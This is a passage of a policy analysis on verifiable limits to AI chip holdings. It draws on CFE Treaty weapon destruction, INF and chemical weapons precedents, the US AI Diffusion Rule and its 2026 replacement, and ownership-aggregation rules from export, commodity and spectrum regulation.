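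| Category | Ceiling per bloc | NATO, 1990 | Warsaw Pact, 1990 | NATO, 1995 | Eastern states, 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 33,191 | 14,156 | 19,061 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 42,949 | 22,585 | 28,764 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 26,953 | 14,869 | 18,455 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 8,372 | 4,301 | 5,873 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 1,701 | 1,283 | 1,466 |

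Each country's "reduction liability" was the number of weapons it had to eliminate, which was at least its holdings minus the maximum its bloc had agreed for it. The treaty used the country's holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever were larger, so a country that bought tanks in between had to eliminate more of them. Destroying a weapon counted toward the liability only if its owner had declared it at signature, so a country could not bring in wrecks from another continent and destroy them in place of its good tanks.

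In each category, a country had to complete 25% of its reductions within 16 months, 60% within 28 months and all of them within 40 months. The treaty formally entered into force on 9 November 1992, but the parties counted the 40 months from 17 July, when they had started to apply it, so the final deadline fell in November 1995.

For the first 120 days, while inspectors checked the opening declarations, a country could run only two reduction sites at once, and after that it could run 20. A chip treaty should also limit destruction until inspectors have checked the declarations, because they can't check a declaration against chips that have already been destroyed.

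### How to destroy a tank

The rules are in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*. An owner had to bring each tank to the reduction site with its hull, turret and main gun. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*, inspectors needed access to these parts because a tank without them could no longer do its military job. The owner could then choose one of four methods:

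- Cut it up. The instructions specify cuts through the gun barrel, the gun's mounting, the ring on which the turret sits and the sides of the hull where the drive comes out.
- Blow it up with charges in the gun, in the turret and on both sides of the hull wall, all fired at the same moment.
- Squash the hull and turret until each is at least 20% narrower.
- Drop a heavy steel ball on it until the hull has cracked in three places and the turret in one.

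Most countries used cutting torches. Poland preferred an eight-ton wrecking ball, which was cheap and quick but needed a specially made pad to withstand the blows. Nobody used explosives or squashing, which were expensive and less efficient, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Aircraft had to be cut into three pieces, away from the joints where the manufacturer had assembled them, so that the owner couldn't bolt them back together.

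Countries could spare a small share of their weapons from destruction. They could convert tanks into bulldozers, fire engines, cranes and other civilian vehicles after removing the turret, disabling the gun and cutting away part of the armour. The limit on conversions was 5.7% of a country's tank allowance or 150 tanks, whichever was greater, up to a maximum of 750. Countries could also use up to 2.5% of the allowance as targets on firing ranges. They could give 1%, or eight tanks if that was more, to museums and monuments, with the engine removed or its compartment filled with concrete.

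The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Inspection* gave foreign inspectors the right to watch weapons being destroyed. The host could not refuse, though it could refuse a surprise inspection elsewhere on its territory. The owner had to announce each batch at least 15 days in advance and keep a register of serial numbers and dates. Inspectors could record the serial numbers or put their own marks on the weapons before destruction, then look for them on the remains. The owner had to keep the remains available for at least three days after the announced destruction period. At the end, both sides signed a report.

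American teams led 142 of these inspections between 1992 and 1995. They only had to check that each tank was the right one and had been cut correctly, not work out what it might be used for.

### What the parties destroyed, and what they moved

By May 1996, the parties had reported more than 58,000 reductions. Both blocs were below every ceiling by the November 1995 deadline, although some former Soviet states had not met their individual obligations. Belarus, for example, still had 548 tanks to eliminate in the third year and had paused work, saying it couldn't afford to continue.

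Total holdings fell further, by 64,854 items between July 1992 and November 1995, but the Federation of American Scientists attributes part of this drop to causes other than the treaty. The United States had pulled forces out of Europe, and Russia, Poland and Ukraine eliminated more than the treaty required because they could not afford to keep so many weapons. Many governments already wanted the reduction that the treaty organised.

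The United States removed much of its equipment from the count without destroying it. NATO allowed members with modern surplus tanks to give them to allies with older ones, who then had to destroy a matching amount of equipment. The United States gave away 1,994 tanks under this arrangement, mostly to Turkey and Greece, and paid contractors to destroy 639. Countries could also export surplus weapons outside the treaty area. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, points out that the high cost of approved destruction encouraged these exports, and calls arming other regions to disarm Europe morally questionable at best.

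The worst dispute began before anyone signed the treaty, when the Soviet Union moved more than 57,000 weapons east of the Urals in the final months of negotiations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, a chapter of an official American history. Another chapter puts the figure at more than 50,000. Both figures are close to half of what the whole Warsaw Pact then declared. The move was legal because the treaty did not yet exist, but the Soviet Union could have moved the weapons back.

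The Soviet Union had also reassigned some of the weapons that remained in Europe to naval infantry (marines), coastal defence and the Strategic Rocket Forces, and claimed that the treaty did not apply to them. The other countries replied that the treaty covered weapons in Europe regardless of which force held them, and ratification stalled for months.

The Soviet Union settled both disputes with pledges on 14 June 1991. It kept its coastal and naval units but agreed to count their 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 guns within its totals. It also agreed to eliminate the same number of each, on top of its existing obligations. It could move half the tanks and guns east of the Urals if it destroyed an equal number there, though tanks could be converted instead. The Rocket Forces kept 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the limits for security.

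The Soviet Union promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 guns already east of the Urals by the end of 1995. Inspectors could not attend, so the results had to be visible to satellites. Russia, which inherited the promise, made slow progress and announced six weeks before the deadline that it would not finish in time. General Dmitri Kharchenko said the weapons were no threat because weather and neglect had made them useless. The other parties did not accept weather damage as a method of destruction. In 1996 they agreed to a new deadline of 2000, and Russia promised to supply documents, leave the hatches of weather-damaged vehicles open and invite experts to look, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

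The contrast between the two sides of the Urals is the most useful evidence here for a chip treaty. Most countries finished on time west of the Urals, where inspectors could attend and the treaty set the methods. Russia, the largest holder to the east, missed its deadline there by years, and outsiders struggled to measure its progress because inspectors couldn't attend. Cost and Russia's economic collapse explain some of the difference, since Russia had to meet its obligations in the west first.

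The Soviet Union's successors divided its weapons in 1992, but the reductions they declared that December added up to 1,789 fewer tanks than the original Soviet obligation. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war, wanted credit for tanks lost in battle, and the treaty gave none. If a company with excess chips broke up, its successors might leave a similar gap, so a chip treaty should require their obligations to add up to the original one.

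Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007, during a wider dispute with NATO over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova and American missile defences. It had also resented the treaty's limits on forces in its northern and southern border regions since the early 1990s. Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports that Russia stopped attending the treaty's consultative meetings in 2015 and formally left on 7 November 2023. According to the Arms Control Association, NATO members announced the same day that they would suspend their own obligations from 7 December. In *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (2023), Sullivan said the suspension would free NATO's planning, deployments and exercises from limits that no longer bound Russia.

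The ceilings no longer apply, but nobody can repair a tank that was destroyed in Poland in 1994 by a ball dropped from a crane, so replacing it would require building a new one.

### Missiles and chemical weapons

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries eliminated 2,692 of them within three years, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet, and each side's inspectors watched the other's eliminations. They burned or exploded the rocket motors and crushed what was left. In the first six months, each country could also eliminate up to 100 missiles by launching them.

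Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear device and the guidance system. This made sense for a missile treaty, but the same rule for chips would let an owner crush the servers and keep the processors.

Because the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a whole class of missile, a single one found after the deadline was a violation. Under a ceiling on chips, to tell whether an owner is over the limit, inspectors who find a chip also have to know how many others the owner has. INF inspectors watched the gates of one missile factory in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, later Russia, for 13 years, since a new missile could have replaced a destroyed one. The United States left the treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of deploying a new missile that violated it.

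Chemical weapons took much longer to destroy. The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks, with a possible extension to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, when the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last of about 72,000 tonnes that members had declared, a total that excludes Syria's hidden weapons. The agents were dangerous to handle, the convention banned burying them or dumping them at sea, and American communities near the depots fought plans to burn them. Chips pose nothing like these hazards, so delays in destroying them would be harder to justify.

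### Destroying a chip, step by step

Article V, paragraph 7 of the draft by Scher and colleagues bans the destruction of AI chips without oversight. Otherwise, a holder could secretly sell 1,000 chips and claim to have shredded them. The technical body approves the destruction methods, and each destruction ends with a certificate. Owners may not salvage or resell components unless the technical body expressly allows it.

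With the CFE rules to fill in the details, the procedure could look like this:

1. The holder announces a batch at least 15 days ahead and lists the serial numbers. Inspectors match them to the baseline declaration. Chips missing from the baseline still have to go, but they earn no credit towards the holder's reductions.
2. Inspectors test a random sample while the chips are still running, to check that they are the declared model. Nvidia builds a unique cryptographic key into each H100, which helps to expose a cheaper chip with a false label. Technicians then remove the boards while inspectors watch, and anything that has to travel goes in sealed containers.
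3. A press drives pins through the processor and every stack of memory but leaves the label readable, so inspectors can compare it with the list one last time. A shredder then breaks up the pieces.
4. Inspectors weigh the debris against what went in and sieve a sample of it for intact parts.
5. Both sides sign a certificate with the serial numbers, models, method, place and date.
6. The technical body deletes the serial numbers from the register and lowers the holder's total by the chips' rated performance.

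The press in step 3 solves the problem that inspectors cannot read serial numbers once chips have been reduced to grit. This problem did not arise with tanks, because CFE inspectors could find their marks on the remains.

The high-bandwidth memory has to be destroyed along with the processor. In an H100, several stacks of it sit beside the processor in the same package. Removing them intact is difficult, but a country short of this memory would have a good reason to try.

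Standards for destroying data help with shredding chips, although their purpose is different. Guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describe three levels of treatment: clear, purge and destroy. The first two can remove the data but leave the device working, so only the third is useful here. The guidelines also include a sample certificate that negotiators could adapt, with spaces for the serial number, the method and the signatures of the people responsible.

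The size of the fragments matters. The international standard ISO/IEC 21964 has seven levels for electronic storage. Level 3 allows fragments of up to 160 square millimetres, so a memory stack, which covers a little over 100, could fall through the shredder whole. Level 4 allows 30 square millimetres, which would break every stack and leave an H100's processor, at 814 square millimetres, in at least 28 pieces.

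Fragments of that size are probably small enough. The US National Security Agency wants solid-state drives ground to 2 millimetres because a larger fragment could still hold readable secrets, but a fragment of a processor can't do any of the processor's work. High-bandwidth memory also loses its contents when the power goes off. For owners concerned about their models and customers' data, the greater risk is in the servers' storage drives, which they can remove and wipe separately.

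Electronics recyclers already shred circuit boards to recover copper and gold, and certification schemes such as R2 require them to record where equipment goes. But R2 ranks reuse above recycling, so a recycler following normal good practice would test a working H100 and sell it. The salvage ban in the Scher draft would forbid this. The ban is also stricter than the CFE protocol, which let owners keep engines and other parts not on the list for destruction. The technical body could reasonably allow recyclers to recover metal from the debris and owners to keep heat sinks and power supplies, but not memory.

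None of this needs to take long. The 40% cut in the earlier example required the larger holder to give up 2 million H100-equivalents. If these were all H100s, mounted eight to a board, there would be 250,000 boards to destroy. If each destruction line handled six boards an hour for 16 hours a day, a hundred lines would finish in 26 days. With two inspectors per line on each of two shifts, they would need 400 inspectors, the most that a CFE country could put on its list. Real lines might be several times slower, but the job would still take only months.

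### Storage, disabling, conversion and transfer

Since a working chip is worth a lot of money, holders would ask for alternatives to the shredder. The table compares the main ones.

| Option | How the holder could reverse it | Main cost | What inspectors can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Buy new chips | The chip's remaining value | The chip has gone for good |
| Storage under seal | Break the seals and reinstall the chips | Guards, space and lost use | The chips are there while inspectors have access |
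| Disabling by software | Unlock the chips | Small, apart from lost use | The chips are off today |
| Conversion to restricted use | Undo the changes | Some lost performance | The changes are in place at each visit |
| Transfer abroad | Buy, borrow or rent the chips back | Often none, since the buyer pays | Who received the chips, if the buyer cooperates |

Under the CFE Treaty, storing a tank did not count as eliminating it. Each bloc could have up to 20,000 tanks, with no more than 16,500 in active units. The rest had to stay at sites with a fence at least 1.5 metres high and no more than three gates, and the owner had to give 42 days' notice before removing any, except for a small number out for maintenance. These rules made stored tanks slower to use, but the tanks still counted towards the 20,000 limit.

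Chips in sealed storage should also keep counting toward the limit, like boxed spares, since their owner could reinstall them. Storage would be most useful at the start of an agreement. A government could switch off and seal its excess chips at once, while the parties built destruction lines and found out whether the others were keeping their promises. Because storage can be reversed, a government that distrusts the agreement would find it easier to accept than immediate shredding, but its rivals would find it less reassuring.

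Methods of disabling chips vary widely. A software lock is cheap but reversible, and inspectors would struggle to show that nobody has kept a copy of the key. Makers could instead design chips with tiny internal fuses that burn out permanently. Scher and colleagues would accept methods that make a chip permanently inoperable, but inspectors would have to trust the maker's account of how the fuses work, which they would not need to do if a pin were driven through the processor.

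Conversion is less promising for chips than for tanks. A T-55 converted into a bulldozer no longer has a gun, but a chip reassigned to selecting advertisements can still train a model. The holder would have to change the hardware, for example by removing the fast links between groups of chips, and could later undo the change by moving the processors to new boards. A treaty could allow some conversion for hospitals and scientific laboratories, with a cap like the 5.7% for tanks, as long as converted chips still counted in full toward the holder's limit.

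Transferring excess chips to another country doesn't reduce the world's stock, but it can help a country meet a limit on national holdings if the recipient stays under its own limit. NATO's gifts to Turkey and Greece show that allies will use such transfers heavily. American companies could similarly sell chips to companies in friendly countries and rent them back. Transfers to a country outside the treaty would be worse because they would put the chips where inspectors have no rights, much as the Soviet Union did with its tanks before signing.

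Collecting chips in a few monitored places would make all these options easier to manage. A related draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that concentrating chips would make it easier for other parties to destroy those of a country that kept violating the agreement. A government might prefer to keep its chips spread out for that reason.

### Where chips differ from tanks

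Chips are much easier to destroy than weapons. A shredder can destroy a chip in seconds, while a crew with cutting torches needed far longer to cut up a weapon. A shredded processor also cannot be repaired.

AI chips are harder to tell apart than heavy weapons. A trained inspector can recognise a T-72 tank from across a field, while two Nvidia chips may contain the same silicon and differ only in which parts the maker has switched on. Satellites cannot help either, so verification depends almost entirely on serial numbers, electronic tests and inspectors on site. Unsupervised destruction is therefore nearly worthless as evidence that the chips have been eliminated.

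The owners' attitudes may matter more than either difference. Most CFE countries were cutting their armies anyway after the Cold War, and several destroyed more than the treaty required. Chip owners, by contrast, want more chips, so they would have strong reasons to delay, to offer their oldest hardware first and to argue, like General Kharchenko, that old equipment is harmless. Offering the oldest chips first does no harm if the limit is based on performance, because an owner would have to shred more of them to get the same credit.

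The CFE timetable would also be far too slow. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 24 times as large after 40 months. Even at the earlier figure of 30 million H100-equivalents delivered a year, factories could replace the larger holder's 2 million in 24 days.

The CFE Treaty could leave tank production alone because the factories were slow and their customers had stopped ordering. The INF Treaty banned production of the missiles it covered and put inspectors at factory gates, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to close their production plants. A treaty that only reduces chip holdings would not need to ban production, but it would need to require that every new chip be recorded before it reached a buyer. Otherwise, holders could shred old chips in front of inspectors while receiving unrecorded new ones somewhere else.

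## The US attempt to cap chip exports by country, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025 the United States tried to use export licences to cap the AI computing power that most countries could buy. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is probably the closest any government has come to setting ceilings on chip holdings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it on 13 January, a week before President Biden left office. The official notice, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), set a compliance deadline of 15 May. Exporters never had to comply, because the Trump administration announced that month that it would not enforce the rule.

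### Three groups of countries

The rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, about 30% of an H100's, and some slower chips with high performance density, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. Exporters needed a licence or an exemption to send these chips anywhere in the world. The full terms are in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulation in a database of AI laws. They divide the world into three groups:

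- **The United States and 18 allies**, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there without a cap.
- **Macau and countries under an American arms embargo**, including China, Iran and North Korea. BIS would normally refuse a licence, and it would also refuse companies based in these places that wanted chips for use elsewhere.
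- **Everyone else.** BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap, and then refuse them.

The third group, by far the largest, included India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members. *Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute IDSA, points out that Singapore, a trusted American partner, was in the same group as Yemen.

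### What a country's cap would buy

Each country in the third group could receive chips with a total TPP of 790 million between 2025 and the end of 2027. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls this the "default" allocation. BIS could raise it by up to 100% for a country whose government gave the United States certain assurances, but the rule named no country that had done so.

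Portugal, for example, was in the third group. Its buyers could import about 49,900 H100s, or 21,900 B200s, each with a TPP of about 36,000, or about 11,000 of a later chip twice as fast as the B200. The total rated computing power would be the same in all three cases, so better chips would save Portugal space and electricity but would not let it import more computing power.

Portugal would still fall behind as the world's stock of chips grew. Its 50,000 H100-equivalents would have been 0.25% of that stock at the end of 2025, but less than 0.04% by the end of 2027 if the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year. Running together at half of peak speed, they would need nearly eight months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. BIS planned to review the caps each year after 2027. It chose not to set later figures in advance because the technology and the security situation were changing, according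 to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

ArentFox Schiff also points out that every country got the same allocation. India, with over 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Iceland, with about 400,000. That comes to one H100-equivalent for every 29,000 Indians and one for every eight Icelanders. A flat cap is easy to write and spares officials an argument about each country's needs, but it would be hard to defend in a treaty that India had to sign.

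The exemption for small orders made the cap much looser than it looked. Each year, a company could import chips with a total TPP of 26.9 million, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. These chips would not have counted towards the cap, because BIS counted only licensed ones. Thirty Portuguese companies buying their full allowance could have imported 51,000 H100s in one year, more than the cap allowed Portugal over three years. Each corporate group had a single allowance, so a company could not get more by creating subsidiaries, but there was no limit on the number of unrelated companies that could use the exemption.

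Exporters had to submit a purchase order with each application, and BIS would generally license only the quantity ordered, usually for one year, so a dealer would have found it difficult to reserve a country's allocation without a real customer. BIS planned to calculate each country's total by adding up licences, and the rule had no provision for subtracting chips that failed. If 5% of Portugal's chips failed each year, it would lose up to 2,500 a year and have no room under the cap to replace them.

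### Larger allowances for approved companies

A company that met strict security conditions could apply to BIS for its own allowance under one of two kinds of approval. A "national validated end user" had a separate cap for each country where BIS had approved it. A "universal validated end user", which had to be based in the United States or one of the 18 allies, had limits that depended on how much computing power it owned.

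| Buyer | Limit in the rule | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Company making small orders | 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 a year |
| Country in the third group | 790 million TPP until the end of 2027 | About 50,000 |
| The same country after giving assurances | Up to 1.58 billion TPP | Up to about 100,000 |
| Company with national approval, in each country | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
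| Company with universal approval, in any one country outside the allied group | 7% of the computing power it owns | 350,000 if it owns 5 million |

The national caps rose every quarter until 2027. In H100-equivalents they are nearly exact multiples of 10,000, so the drafters seem to have chosen a number of H100s and converted it into TPP. An approved company running its full 2027 allowance at half of peak speed could have completed a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five weeks.

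Companies with universal approval could place no more than 25% of their computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. Google, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, could have put 1.25 million outside the allied group, including up to 350,000 in Portugal. The percentages influenced where companies built but didn't limit how much, so if Google's total had doubled, both figures would have doubled too. A company that had reached the 7% limit in a country would have had to add 93 chips elsewhere for every 7 it added there.

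BIS explains in its answers to exporters that chips belonging to companies it had vetted and approved did not count towards the host country's cap, so the cap limited only unapproved buyers. Google alone could therefore have installed seven times as many H100-equivalents in Portugal as all of the country's unapproved buyers could import under licence.

In return, approved companies accepted conditions that a stockpile agreement could also include. They had to report twice a year on the type and number of chips at each facility, keep records for BIS to audit, and dispose of old chips in a way that officials could verify. Their data centres needed guard patrols or intrusion alarms, and server rooms could not have windows. A company seeking national approval also had to show that it could prove its chips had not left the country. One suggested method was to time signals between a chip and nearby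 secure servers, because a long delay would suggest that the chip was somewhere else.

Approved companies could stop counting chips that were lost, damaged, broken, moved or sold. They had to report these changes, but didn't first need an inspector's certificate, which Scher and colleagues' draft would require. An auditor could have caught a false report later, though perhaps after the chips had reached another buyer.

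### Differences from a stockpile limit

BIS would have counted only the chips it licensed from the beginning of 2025 toward a country's cap, not the chips the country already had. The rule nonetheless described the caps as limits on the "cumulative installed base", which sounds like a limit on holdings. A country that had bought 30,000 H100s in 2024 could have added another 50,000, for a total of 80,000, under the same allowance as a country that had started with none.

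The caps also did not apply to chips from outside the American supply chain. The rule had a very wide reach because it covered chips made abroad with American technology, but a Portuguese company could have bought Huawei chips without using any of Portugal's allocation. Only approved companies had to show that they did not depend on advanced Chinese chips.

The United States set these limits without any other country's agreement and did not limit itself. An exporter can impose such a cap for as long as buyers need its goods. It can enforce the cap by refusing new orders, without sending inspectors abroad to destroy anything. For the same reason, negotiators would have learned little from even full enforcement about opening declarations or the removal of excess chips. The rule also couldn't have slowed the largest holders much, since they are American and could have kept buying chips for their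 data centres at home.

### Criticism and defence

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that the rule pressed countries to choose between the United States and China. It warned that many might choose China because only the United States was threatening to cut them off. Nvidia called the rule misguided and said it would squander America's technological advantage. The European Commission objected to the unequal treatment of EU members.

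Nvidia had sales to lose, but the argument about China doesn't depend on Nvidia's motives. The argument was weak in the short run because Huawei made few AI chips and had plenty of customers at home. A Portuguese company that reached the cap in 2026 would probably have rented from an American cloud provider instead. ITIF's warning looks much stronger over ten years, because a permanent cap would have given more than a hundred countries a reason to welcome any supplier outside the American system, including Huawei.

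The Biden administration wanted to keep AI development from moving abroad and to have other countries rely on American technology, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These aims conflict if the only tool is an export ban. The allowances for approved companies were meant to reconcile them. Other countries could have large data centres, but mostly ones run by companies that the US government trusted and that kept most of their chips in allied countries.

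*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas, 2025), an analysis for the think tank CSIS, calls the rule sweeping and interventionist but also "in some ways" carefully modulated. It suggests that the rule may be the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history. Anthropic supported the rule more openly. In April 2025 it asked BIS to keep the controls and to reduce the amount that buyers could import without review, because smugglers could exploit the exemption. The request was sensible, since thirty companies could together have bought more than a country's cap in a year.

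When BIS dropped the rule in May 2025, it said the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. It told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025) and promised a replacement.

BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of its allocation each country had used, but the page lists its last update as 15 January 2025, two days after the rule came out. There is therefore no record of a country approaching its cap or of BIS refusing an order because of one. The rule is good evidence that officials can write a ceiling in TPP and divide it between countries and companies, but it is not evidence that such a ceiling would hold.

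### The rule of November 2026

BIS took a year and a half to produce the replacement. It released the new rule on 16 November 2026, and the rule was published and took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the provisions this removes, including the worldwide licence requirement, the exemption for small orders and the scheme for approved data centres.

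The new rule mainly covers chips that Chinese companies rent from data centres in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China, Macau or an embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. Data centres that share workloads count together towards this threshold. An operator may also need permission to start renting already installed chips to such a customer.

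A Chinese company renting just under the threshold could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about a month at half of peak speed, but would need 42 years for one the size of Grok 4's. It might try to get around the limit by renting 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centres. BIS could stop this only if someone noticed and if it treated the ten rentals as linked, which it probably would if the chips worked on the same job.

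Suppliers are supposed to notice prohibited uses, so they have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that if a data centre refuses to provide this information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of the prohibited use. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and existing operations have 90 days to find out whether they need a licence.

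The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. Applying the exemption requires knowing what the rented chips are being used for.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states in its summary of the rule that these countries present an unusually high risk of chips being diverted elsewhere. Exports to about 40 countries already required licences, by Legal 500's count, and the new rule adds a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some approved parties, according to Holland & Knight. Companies based in the United States are exempt in the five countries, but Katten notes that the exemption requires monthly reporting.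 The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list.

The new rule doesn't cap the total number of chips any country can import. Malaysia's unapproved buyers now have to apply and wait, whereas under the old rule they could have calculated how much more they could import. American companies can still build there without a cap, and they no longer have to keep the share of their computing power in Malaysia below 7%.

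The rule could also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

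## Limits on companies: affiliates, split ownership and rented chips

A ceiling on each company's chips needs an aggregation rule, which counts the holdings of related companies as one total. Without such a rule, a company with 5 million H100-equivalents could meet a ceiling of 500,000 by splitting its chips equally among ten new subsidiaries. The paperwork might take a few weeks, and the company would not have to move any chips.

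A company could also put chips in a joint venture, or in a financing vehicle, which is a separate firm that buys equipment and rents it to one user. The vehicle legally owns the equipment, which it buys with investors' money and loans secured by the equipment and the future rent. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI was arranging about $20 billion through such a vehicle, which would buy Nvidia chips for the Colossus 2 data centre and rent them to xAI for five years. Companies usually do this to raise money, not to avoid regulation. But a ceiling based only on legal title would not count any of those chips towards xAI's limit, even though xAI would run all of them.

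### Owner, operator, customer or lender

The legal owner of a chip is the easiest holder to identify, because it appears in sales records. The data-centre operator, which may be another company, controls access to the servers, so inspectors would need its cooperation. A cloud customer decides what the chips compute. A lender normally cannot use the chips, but may be able to seize them if the borrower stops paying.

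Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. If the chips were all TPUv7s, they would amount to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, twice what all Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. An ownership test would count them towards Google's ceiling, except for any that Anthropic bought.

Renting chips can also change which country they count towards. Harithas reported a forecast that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, would lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At Epoch AI's 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that could power about 450,000 H100s. The forecast predates the November 2026 rule on remote access, and some of the capacity may not be for AI. If the data centres' owners also owned the chips, an ownership test would not count them towards China's total, even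 though they would equal about two-fifths of what Chinese companies owned.

Who should count as the holder of rented chips depends on what the parties fear. The customer matters most if they want to prevent a large training run, but the owner and operator matter more if they fear that someone will break the agreement, because a company that controls the building can cancel a customer's contract and take back the chips.

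### Where to set the ownership threshold

BIS set the ownership threshold at 50% in its affiliates rule of September 2025. The rule applies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters generally need a licence to supply. Before the rule, a separately incorporated subsidiary of a listed company escaped the restrictions unless BIS listed it too. BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025) that listed companies could avoid the restrictions by creating new foreign companies, which BIS then had to find and add to the list.

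Under the affiliates rule, the restrictions extend to any foreign company in which one or more listed parties own a total of at least 50%, directly or indirectly. In an example from BIS, two listed companies own 35% and 15% of a third company, so the rule covers it. If the third company owns 50% of a fourth, the rule covers the fourth too, even though the two listed companies' combined share of it is only 25%.

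Adding the stakes of separate owners would work for a national ceiling. For example, a firm owned 35% by one Chinese company and 15% by another could count as Chinese. Adding the stakes would make less sense for a company ceiling, since neither owner has a majority and the two may be competitors.

The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025. The bureau has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States agreed to suspend the rule in return for China suspending restrictions on rare-earth exports. If one party to a chip treaty could suspend the treaty's aggregation rule alone, it could likewise offer to do so in return for concessions.

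A listed party can avoid a 50% threshold by owning 49% of a company. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out that the rule tests ownership, so it does not automatically cover a company that a listed party controls through board seats or management rights. BIS treats large minority stakes and shared directors as warning signs that exporters must investigate. The US Treasury, whose sanctions rule BIS copied, went further in 2019. As a condition of lifting sanctions on the Russian energy company En+, it required Oleg Deripaska to cut his stake from about 70% to under 45% and give up control of the board.

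A much lower threshold applies to American commodity traders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits the number of futures contracts that a speculator may hold in crops such as wheat. The test in CFTC's *Aggregation of Positions* (2016) requires a trader to add up three groups of positions:

- those in accounts whose trading it controls
- those in accounts where it has an ownership interest of 10% or more
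- those of anyone it is acting with under an express or implied agreement

The CFTC includes ownership because ownership is usually clear, while officials would have to investigate control case by case. But it has loosened the rule considerably. In 2013 it proposed that owners of up to 50% could exempt themselves by filing a notice, while majority owners would have to ask permission. After companies objected, the final rule let even a 100% owner use the notice, which takes effect on filing. The main condition is that the parent and subsidiary trade independently, without knowing about each other's trades, and have written procedures to ensure this.

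Senator Carl Levin opposed any exemptions above 25%, and any at all before the CFTC had reviewed the facts. Other critics warned that traders would set up more subsidiaries. The CFTC replied that a parent and subsidiary meeting its conditions would be no more able to coordinate than two unrelated people.

That answer is reasonable for wheat, because two trading desks that don't know each other's positions can't easily push up a price together. It is a poor one for chips, because a parent company could still combine its subsidiaries' chips later, even if the subsidiaries know nothing of each other's plans.

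The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set its threshold between these two when it capped how much radio spectrum a mobile company could hold. A company and everyone under common control with it could together hold at most 45 megahertz in any one area, or 55 in rural areas. A stake of 20% or more in another licensee counted toward the cap. A company at its limit could therefore own 19% of a competitor that was also at its limit.

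The FCC multiplied the percentages when a stake was held through other companies. A company with 40% of a firm that owned 40% of a licensee had a 16% interest in the licensee, which was too small to count. Multiplying shows more accurately who profits from an asset, but it also makes an asset easier to hide behind a long chain of companies.

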